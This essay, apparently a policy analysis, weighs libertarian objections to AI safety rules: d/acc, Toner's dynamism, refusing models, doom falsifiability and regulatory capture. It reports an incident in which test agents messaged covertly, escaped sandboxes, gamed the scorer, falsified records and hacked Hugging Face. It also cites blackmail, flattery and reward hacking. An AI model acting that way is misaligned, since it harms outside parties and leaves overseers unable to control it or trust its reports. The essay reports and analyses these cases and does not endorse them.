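Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum and donated to MIRI, would rather change which technologies people develop. In November 2023, he answered Andreessen's manifesto with the essay "My techno-optimism". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent social media account warning of extinction had ever shared approvingly.

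Buterin told Wiblin that he took seriously both the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear that it would create a totalitarian world government. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at about 10 per cent in 2023 and at 8 or 9 per cent the following year. Unchained reported that he complained that both camps had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

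Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to an older idea that humanity should speed up technologies that make it safer and hold back dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces this idea to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Buterin added a concern about who ends up in charge.

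In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin sorts technologies by whether they help defenders more than attackers, and by whether they spread power or concentrate it. A medieval castle passes the first test but fails the second, because it protected the lord and left the peasants dependent on him. Encryption and air filters pass both. He thinks the tests are connected, because people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a strong protector, who may never give up power. He also asks whether a technology mainly helps people survive or thrive, and finds that many do both. For example, solar panels and batteries can keep a town running in an emergency and make energy cheaper the rest of the time.

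He imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show what defence without central control might look like. Buildings already filter their air, and cheap pocket testers detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected, and the outbreak dies away without a lockdown. If those people infected nobody, the outbreak would shrink as long as each case would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others. For a virus that normally spreads to four, the filters would first have to prevent more than a third of infections. The scenario therefore depends on people installing a lot of equipment years in advance.

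Buterin explained his disagreement with Andreessen to Wiblin through a cartoon of a boy on a road with a bear behind him. In the accelerationist version, the road leads only to a bright castle, so the boy should run. In Buterin's version, the road forks, and one branch leads to a dark castle. The bear still makes it dangerous to stand still, but the boy has to choose his direction. Andreessen trusts markets to make most of that choice, while Buterin doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will produce enough defensive technology.

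Against treaty advocates, he argues that a slowdown cannot last forever in a world that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. He also argues that central authorities can cause the disaster they are supposed to prevent, citing Covid, which government-funded research may have started and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. He expects any safety law to exempt the government's own military by default, although he considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

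The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety advocates, who argued that filters, vaccines and secure software may take decades to spread, while superintelligence might be only about five years away. He accepted that in that case people might also have to slow dangerous work, and he proposed two ways to do it.

He would start with legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for the companies that offer or develop it. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital with careless security might then have to pay for what an intruder did with its computers. This would encourage everyone to fix their software, but many people would see it as punishing the victim of a burglary.

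If liability was not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer laptops, would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a new authorisation every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would apply to all these chips at once, so nobody could switch off one company and spare another.

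At the rates of progress that Belrose and Barnett cited, the computing power a given budget buys effectively doubles every seven months, so a 90 per cent cut would undo about two years of progress and a 99 per cent cut about four. That is a substantial delay for a measure that leaves private computers alone. But all three bodies must sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing. Buterin's design therefore prevents favouritism much better than it prevents blackmail. When time is short, d/acc also has to rely on a central authority, although one with much less discretion than a regulator who decides case by case.

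Buterin discussed the economics of concentration in *Vitalik* (2026), an essay on the balance of power that appeared in translation. Large organisations used to be held back by internal quarrels, the difficulty of coordinating many people, and leaks of their ideas to competitors. Automation reduces the quarrels and the coordination problems, and software that customers cannot inspect or modify reduces the leaks. In Buterin's example, someone with twice your resources makes slightly more than twice your progress, and has 2.02 times your resources a year later. If every further doubling of the lead adds the same advantage, the lead takes about 48 years to grow from twofold to fourfold. In an economy moving ten times as fast, it takes about five.

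Buterin wants governments to promote the spread of technology, for instance by banning non-compete agreements or by taxing products that keep their technology secret. Many libertarians would reject the tax as meddling. The tax also conflicts with part of the case for safety, since spreading technology in order to spread power would also spread any dangerous abilities that came with it. Buterin's first test, whether a technology favours defence, is supposed to prevent this, but a general-purpose AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people repairing the software and the people attacking it.

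### Toner on dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, thinks critics have misdescribed what is wrong with AI safety proposals. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which Thierer had recommended to her. Postrel, the *Reason* editor, contrasted dynamism, a world of constant discovery and competition, with stasis, a world that values control and stability.

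Toner finds it absurd to call safety advocates anti-technology, since the ones she knows are early adopters who admire the industrial revolution. She also rejects the idea that they cannot tolerate risk, because many like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. But she concedes that some of their proposals are stasist, including:

- The worldwide, real-time surveillance in Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. She isn't sure how far he meant it as a recommendation.
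- The assumption that fewer leading AI projects are better, and perhaps that there should be only one, because a few could coordinate more easily and governments could supervise them more easily.
- Attempts to prevent misuse mainly by keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.
- The campaign in 2023 for licences to train frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* had offered licensing as one option among several, but for months people in AI policy who focused on existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation. Toner helped run two workshops on the idea that August and concluded that it was not feasible at the time.

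She also dislikes the habit of asking for a "theory of victory". Most answers she has heard involve a single project that builds AGI, with little thought about what that project should do with its power afterwards.

Postrel's preferred rules let people act on their own knowledge, make enforceable commitments, criticise one another and compete. Toner therefore favours transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits, openly available models and defensive technology. She makes one exception, wanting some precautionary "friction" before anyone openly releases a frontier model. She writes that she doesn't "really have" complete solutions.

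Dynamism works by trial and error, and people have to survive an error to learn from it. Toner agrees, writing that a world where humans were dead or powerless would not be dynamic, however active its machines were, and that preventing such a world is the first step. Yet most of her preferred measures would help people notice a dangerous system without giving anyone the power to stop it. A published safety plan restrains a careless company only if someone, such as a customer, insurer, court or regulator, acts on it.

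Toner replies to people who ask for stronger control that their remedies do harm even if the danger is not real. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a technology is so dangerous that only mass surveillance could contain it. People would live under the surveillance in all ten cases, but it would do good in only one. Toner adds that many technologies may be only moderately dangerous, with outcomes that depend on how societies and institutions handle them. This is a strong argument against building a permanent surveillance system in advance, though it matters less for someone as confident of disaster as Yudkowsky.

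### Models that refuse orders

Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The magazine agrees with Anthropic about the dangers but opposes regulation and a moratorium on datacentres. It wants developers to train AI models to hold libertarian and humane values, so that the models themselves refuse to take part in abuses.

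The idea comes from the cypherpunks, activists who used encryption to protect privacy because they did not trust governments to show restraint. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, advises developers to build systems that leave no "head that the state can point a gun at". A model that refused to search the private messages of millions of people would restore some of the protection that officials once provided by disobeying orders.

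Good encryption, however, keeps a message secret even from the people who wrote the program, whereas a model refuses because its developer trained it to. The developer, or anyone else with a copy and enough skill, can often train it to comply, and a government that took control of the model could do the same. Training therefore leaves a "head" to threaten, and the protection holds only if the company is willing and able to resist.

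Having a model refuse some requests also leaves somebody with the power to decide which ones. If the company decides, a few executives can overrule an elected government. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained that Anthropic wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". If the government decides, it may permit the abuses that refusals are supposed to prevent. Reason magazine cites OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, so the department could loosen the restriction by changing its policy.

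Reason trusts neither AI executives nor officials to protect liberty indefinitely, but someone has to choose a model's first values because the model can't. Competition helps, because if several companies publish what their models will refuse, buyers can choose among them and no single firm sets the rules for everyone. But a government can also choose the company that refuses least, as OpenAI's deal suggests. A short public list of things models will never help with, such as canceling an election or firing on peaceful protesters, would probably win wider agreement than a full libertarian philosophy. Courts could settle some disputes about what the list meant.

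A model that refuses orders also worries people who fear losing control of AI, because they want humans to be able to correct a system whose judgement is wrong. Snowden likewise wants people to be able to override an AI's decisions, such as one about a loan. One compromise is a model that declines to help but never resists being switched off or retrained. This protects people from an AI that resists control, but it also lets a determined government remove the refusal. Refusals would then delay the abuse and create witnesses to it, much as an officer's resignation does, but people would still have to stop it.

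### Which measures the arguments support

Not all of these arguments support the measures that safety advocates propose. MIRI's draft treaty relies on the kind of centralisation that Toner and Buterin distrust. The coup argument gives the treaty more support, because if nobody develops AI that can replace an army, nobody can use it to seize power. But that holds only if the treaty also binds governments, as Yudkowsky's 2023 plan would have done. A treaty that exempted militaries could leave armies and intelligence agencies with exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is what Davidson and his co-authors fear.

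California's SB 53 fits Toner's approach much better because it relies on transparency. But a company that had secretly trained its models to serve its chief executive would be unlikely to disclose this in its published safety plan. Someone independent would have to test the models and interview employees. The coup argument therefore supports adding audits and extending whistleblower protection beyond the safety staff whom SB 53 mainly covers. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could serve the same purpose if the evaluators could look for hidden loyalties and publish their findings.

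The arguments also support limits on the state, which laws aimed at AI developers do not provide. A legislature could require government agencies to buy AI from several suppliers, keep people responsible for arrests and the use of force, and record the instructions officials give to military AI. Libertarians could support all of these rules without giving regulators new authority over private developers.

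## Whether the evidence of danger justifies exceptional rules

Many libertarians would happily restrict government agencies' use of AI, but they would want evidence that AI is unusually dangerous before accepting special rules for the companies that develop it. In June 2023, Andreessen asked how anyone could test the claim that AI might kill everyone, and what result would prove it false. Yudkowsky and Soares gave critics a clearer position to attack in September 2025, when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book restates Yudkowsky's case for a worldwide ban, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight.

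### Chilson on prediction and steering

In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes what it needs to prove. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, so any sufficiently intelligent system tries to change the world by definition. Chilson treats prediction and steering as separate abilities. Google Maps predicts how long a drive will take, but it can't clear the traffic. He thinks language models likewise only predict, and "have no ability to act in the world". Companies use them to build agents that carry out tasks on their own, but he says engineers design the planning and acting parts with traditional methods that people can understand.

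He also borrows from Hayek's tradition. Nobody fully understands a market, yet markets predict shortages and direct resources, and they have made people rich. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does, and no amount of computing can predict some of them accurately. This is a good argument that an AI could not be all-powerful, but it could still do enormous damage without controlling the results. Twentieth-century planners couldn't predict their economies either, and some of them starved millions of people.

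The definition matters less than Chilson thinks, because Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to expect steering. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they think training an AI to succeed also trains it to pursue success. A reviewer points out in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that their book hardly argues that a superintelligence must have long-term goals, when it might just answer questions extremely well. The reviewer took little comfort from this, because AI companies are trying to build agents.

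### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, focus on the lack of evidence of danger. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the debate, and Barnett had already argued against the pause letter. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of AI training that makes predictions about existing AI, not for a demonstration of a superintelligence that kills people.

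Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as signs of "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are thoroughly human. They add that such behaviour is rare, even though millions of people use AI every day.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendliness weak evidence that it is safe, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Their critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies. They argue that the colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligence.

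Two further disagreements are more technical:

- Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for having children and ended up with people who crave ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution could shape motives only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain. Training adjusts every connection in an AI directly, which they think is more like raising a child. Someone brought up to think that lending at interest is wrong will probably think so too. A commenter objected that engineers make these adjustments with a simple rule and a rough measure of success, so they control much less than it seems.
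- Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will get one try, because engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. The critics expect a long period in between. Microsoft, they point out, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot conquer the world, and AI will pass through a similar stage in which people can find and fix problems. They say this process made GPT-5 far more obedient than GPT-1.

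The commenter is probably right about control, because an AI can score well on a rough measure without doing what its engineers wanted. Kraus agrees with the critics that the book does not show a sharp break between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill them.

### Predictions that both sides can make

The critics' charge that predictions of danger are unfalsifiable also applies to their own position. Both sides expect today's AI to behave well most of the time and to cheat occasionally. They disagree about an AI that nobody has built, and the prediction that people will be able to control it is just as hard to test in advance as the prediction that they won't.

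Commenters on the essay also said that a logical argument can be evidence without an experiment. Engineers can work out that a bridge will collapse before anyone builds it, but they use laws they have tested on other structures, and nobody has comparable laws for superintelligence.

Some commenters tried to settle the matter by betting. One sceptic, who put the chance of any single being dominating all others within ten years below 0.001 per cent, offered to bet up to $10,000. Because nobody could collect winnings after extinction, they discussed having the sceptic pay the worried commenter $1,000 in 2026. If the world still existed around 2035, the worried commenter would pay back $2,000 plus investment returns. They hadn't agreed on terms, partly because the sceptic saw a 25 per cent chance that the other person would default for ordinary reasons.

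The reviewer for The Argument thinks the book fails to prove its title but still calls building superintelligence "ludicrously dangerous". These views are consistent, since a regulator can ground an aeroplane without proof that it will crash. However, a permanent worldwide ban needs much better evidence than a week's grounding for inspection.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

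OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. During training in May and June, some agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal software store, and some used the store to reach the internet. The store crashed in early July, and staff rebuilt it and resumed testing. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

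The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents had no safe way to give up. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Greenblatt (2026) summarised what they found:

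- Within four hours of the first message, the agents had a method of getting the answer to any task without doing it.
- They mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers they had obtained by cheating, and spent days trying to deceive it.
- About 1,200 agents used the board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to find out how the scorer worked.
- More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Those the investigators saw were easily noticed trials.
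- The agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its scorer never checked how an agent got its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores. One agent noted that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion, readers praised another agent that had refused to take part.

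The investigators covered only the week from 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI had agreed to a narrow inquiry. One LessWrong reader wanted them to have the access that air-crash investigators get. The main facts are still well established, because OpenAI's account matches the investigators' on the central events, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

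According to LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also announced serious failures to contain agents that summer. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other companies. The institute described unusual autonomy and deception by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests.

### Misalignment, bad security or hype

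In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander treated the incident as early confirmation. He conceded that a hacking test encourages hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and that its sandbox may have been faulty. He still called the incident misalignment, because the paperclip maximiser also does what it was told to do, in a way nobody wanted. Early language models mostly imitated people, which made such stories seem out of date. But companies now also train models to complete long tasks, and he thinks this gives the models goals.

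OpenAI's findings support him. Attempts to probe the test system and to communicate without permission became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and OpenAI thinks that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed. This counts against Chilson's account of agents, because language models acted in the world and their training seems to have shaped how they did it. The evidence fits his point about complex systems better, since the agents misjudged the scorer and got in each other's way.

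The incident only partly supports Yudkowsky. One commenter on the Mechanize essay recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles. Barnett and colleagues had named this kind of failure, which engineers call reward hacking, among the most plausible future risks. But their hope that companies will learn from mistakes looks weaker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. A team had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand why the messages mattered.

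Many security specialists blamed OpenAI more than its models. Klonick (2026), a law professor and a scholar at the classical-liberal Institute for Humane Studies, wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She accused OpenAI of presenting its own carelessness as proof of how powerful its product was. She wrote a month before the fuller reports, and a badly built sandbox does not explain why hundreds of agents escaped from it together. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly called the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded it was both.

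An opinion article in CyberScoop concluded that "Existing frameworks suffice" once officials apply them to AI agents, a view many libertarians would like. Hacking is already a crime, and Hugging Face could presumably sue. But LawAI thinks it is far from clear that the incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois covered the breach, and Klonick notes that most AI rules do not apply to a company's internal tests. She wants mandatory reporting, independent audits, security standards and liability for harm to outsiders. People can support these measures without believing in superintelligence, though they would still be new rules for AI companies.

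The technology commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) argued in *Some of All Fears* that everyone needed to relax, calling the damage "exceptionally limited" and the wider fears "vague and unfalsifiable". He recalled that in 2019 Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. False alarms are a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but they are little evidence about an attack that two companies have confirmed.

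Hugging Face's experience as the victim of an attack gave opponents of strict controls a better argument. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to investigate and had to rely on Chinese ones. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had hindered the company's investigation. The New York Sun's *Head of company hit by rogue AI model backs consequences for attacks* reported that its chief executive later backed consequences for such attacks but was wary of giving federal officials power to shut models down.

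### How far to update

Some invented numbers show why the same incident changed people's estimates of the risk by such different amounts. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance of an incident like this by now if AI is going to cause extinction, and a 60 per cent chance even if it isn't, because companies are careless and reward hacking is an old problem. The incident is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so the odds of extinction should rise by half. Somebody who had put the risk at 1 per cent should move to about 1.5 per cent, and Alexander would go from 33 per cent to about 42.

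Now suppose someone thought such an incident had only a 10 per cent chance of happening if AI was going to prove harmless, because they believed language models could not act. The incident should then raise their odds of danger ninefold, taking a probability of 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. So the people with most reason to change their minds are those who had said nothing like this could happen.

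The incident shows that AI agents can exceed their instructions, cooperate without permission and harm strangers. This justifies asking who audits a laboratory's tests and who pays for the damage, but it is far from showing that a superintelligence would kill everyone. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the models never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down. Nothing in the transcripts suggests a plan to harm humanity.

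### What should change minds

Sceptics should become more worried if agents deliberately deceive the people investigating them, or copy themselves to computers their developer does not control and keep running. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants answered after such incidents, including whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would work. Sceptics should also worry more if stronger models keep doing the same thing after companies remove the cause, because patching would then look much less reliable than Barnett and colleagues expect.

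Safety advocates should become less worried if the remedies keep working through several generations of more capable models, in independent tests that the models cannot tell from ordinary work. Yudkowsky can answer that no test on a weak AI settles what a strong one will do. That may be true, but he should name some weaker evidence that would count. One candidate is a tool that reads an AI's aims from its internal workings and correctly predicts what it will do next. Alexander describes a test in which Anthropic's crude version of such a tool indicated that a Claude model was considering how to cover its tracks after finding an answer key.

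A year without a serious incident should not change either side's view much, and neither should another escape from a badly built sandbox. Amodei came closer to setting a deadline on 12 September 2026, when he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Because he claimed only that agents could be capable of this, the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong, and testers would have to measure the ability in simulation. If the best agents still come nowhere near it in September 2027, people should give his next warning less weight.

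## Whether AI safety rules serve incumbent companies

Many critics dismissed Amodei's September warning from the start because they think fear of AI benefits Anthropic. They accuse the company of regulatory capture, in which firms steer the regulation that governs them to their own benefit. Libertarians usually explain this with a story about alcohol.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid of losing them.

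In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how moral campaigners and people who stand to profit can support the same law. Baptists campaign for the law because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want it because it shuts down their legal competitors for a day. Without either group having to lie or even meet the other, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and the bootleggers profit from it.

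Yandle added that regulators prefer simple rules that treat every company alike, because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances for mistakes. Such rules tend to suit large companies, which can spread the cost of complying over more sales.

In his June 2023 a16z essay, Andreessen applied the story to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, while his bootleggers want rules that protect them from competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the financial crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, two years before the law, so their size is weaker evidence for his view than it seems.

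Andreessen also wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". That stretches the theory, because bootleggers profit when the law closes competing bars, while safety researchers have no product to sell to AI companies' customers. Researchers do have an interest in keeping the public worried, since worry attracts grants. But many of them chose the work because they were already worried, and by the same reasoning Andreessen has a financial interest in optimism because he invests in AI companies.

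### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, in response to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but when people turn on the light now, Clark wrote, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

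One of Clark's examples was a case of reward hacking that he and Amodei had described at OpenAI in 2016. An AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire to score more points. Clark called himself an optimist about the technology and asked for fairly modest rules, under which the public would force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also predicted that there would "surely be some crisis" and said that a crisis lets policymakers attempt more ambitious things, which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use a crisis to pass stronger rules.

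Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). After the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, Sacks told him that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states, 404 Media reported. The two accusations do not fit together well, because a company that wants rules for ideological reasons is one of Yandle's Baptists, not a bootlegger seeking profit.

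In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) emphasised his agreement with the administration, including Vice President JD Vance. According to The Decoder, he defended Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 as a practical step while Congress did nothing, and said the bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that Sacks was still making the charge, accusing Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. The article also reported a complaint that Amodei's warnings were increasing opposition to datacentres and making business harder for AI companies. If so, frightening the public is a risky way for Anthropic to protect its profits, since it needs datacentres as much as its competitors do.

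When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted his post. Sacks argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". If they refused to slow down on their own, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

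Sacks's test cannot distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one, because even a sincere company might insist on an agreement or a law if slowing down alone could lose it customers. But Sacks is right to be wary of an agreement, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from deciding together how fast to improve their products. Some critics who do not object to regulation share his suspicion. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

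### Who asked for which rules

Large AI companies disagreed about safety rules, and some changed sides. If the rules protected all of these companies, one would expect them all to have supported the rules.

Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, which is close to what an incumbent seeking protection from competitors would want. By 2025, OpenAI's president was financing opponents of strict regulation, and The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had used legal threats against supporters of SB 53. In September 2026, Altman endorsed pacing. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and it opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

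Anthropic has since asked for more. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. It also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and measures against "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. These proposals have quite different effects on competition:

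| Rule | Who bears most of the cost | Who could gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans, only for companies above a revenue threshold | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Smaller developers, slightly |
| Government approval before release | Any developer near the frontier, especially a new one | Established developers with a product already on sale |
| Limits on distillation and chip exports | Chinese developers and American chip makers | Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of closed models |
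| A light federal law that overrides state laws (preemption) | People whom stricter state laws would have protected | AI developers and their investors |

SB 53 looks least like regulatory capture, because its main industry supporter is one of the few companies that must obey it. The limits on distillation would protect Anthropic most directly. They could still be justified if they kept dangerous abilities away from hostile governments, but Anthropic's assurance should not be enough to establish that.

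### How a threshold changes who pays

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, complains that audits are fixed costs, which a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose every AI company has to buy an audit for $2 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% |
| $50 million | 4% |
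| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% |

Without an exemption, the audit could close the first company. A threshold of $500 million exempts the first two, and the third can easily afford to pay. The same audit could therefore put startups out of business or hardly affect competition, depending on whether the law includes such an exemption.

A threshold does not remove every advantage of size, because a company with $500 million in revenue still pays a share of it 100 times as large as one with $50 billion. Startups can also outgrow the exemption quickly. One that earns $20 million and triples its revenue each year will pass $500 million in three years, though by then the audit would cost it less than 0.4 per cent of revenue. A threshold based on computing power could also cover a new company that spends heavily on training before it has any customers, while one based on revenue would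 not.

Delay is a more serious problem than the price of an audit. Suppose a regulator takes three months to approve a model, and a startup with nothing else to sell spends $10 million a month while it waits. The delay costs the startup $30 million, or 15 times the price of a $2 million audit, while an established company keeps selling last year's model. Anthropic's proposal to let governments block releases therefore deserves much closer scrutiny than its support for SB 53. A regulator that could only stop a release after finding evidence of serious danger would protect incumbents less than one that had to approve every release in advance.

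The Townhall column favors liability instead, because companies would pay more when their products did more harm. It complains that Amodei's September essay does not mention liability. That omission proves little, but critics would have good evidence of capture if a company offered to accept audits in return for protection from lawsuits.

### Evaluators and philanthropists

The plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies also raises the question of who chooses them. Amodei named METR, which Sacks called "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

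These connections would be a good reason not to let Anthropic pick its own inspector, even if everyone involved was honest. They do not show that METR has ever favoured Anthropic. A court or public agency could assign evaluators from several organisations, and companies could pay into a common fund.

A Townhall column makes a broader charge about the donors, that "the people who own Anthropic" also fund the movement to regulate it. It points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and financed safety groups. The column claims that Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety "advocacy", but Fortune (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy, where he is the main donor, takes a more technical approach and funds alignment research. Some of the money does reach campaigners. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced Humans First, a campaign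 aimed at conservatives, to a Center for AI Safety project with early funding from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI fits a "Baptist", who backs regulation out of moral conviction, much better than a "bootlegger", who backs it for profit, because MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid much of Anthropic's business. The Dossier, which accuses "doomers" of wanting to control AI themselves, concedes that most of them are sincere.

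### Political money on both sides

The accusers have money at stake too. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 and favours light federal rules over differing state laws. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The largest donors included Greg Brockman and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each.

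A rival network called Public First supports stricter rules. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of federal filings, Sledge (2026) found that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went towards electing candidates. But Anthropic's money can still support election spending indirectly, by covering the nonprofit's other work and leaving more of other donors' money for elections.

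Xataka's September comparison of the two sides, which counted only $20 million from Anthropic, was therefore misleading. Public First Action said that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported. CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, relayed by UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, even has the supporters of safeguards slightly ahead:

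| Spending on races for Congress | Leading the Future | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | about $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total | about $34 million | $39 million |

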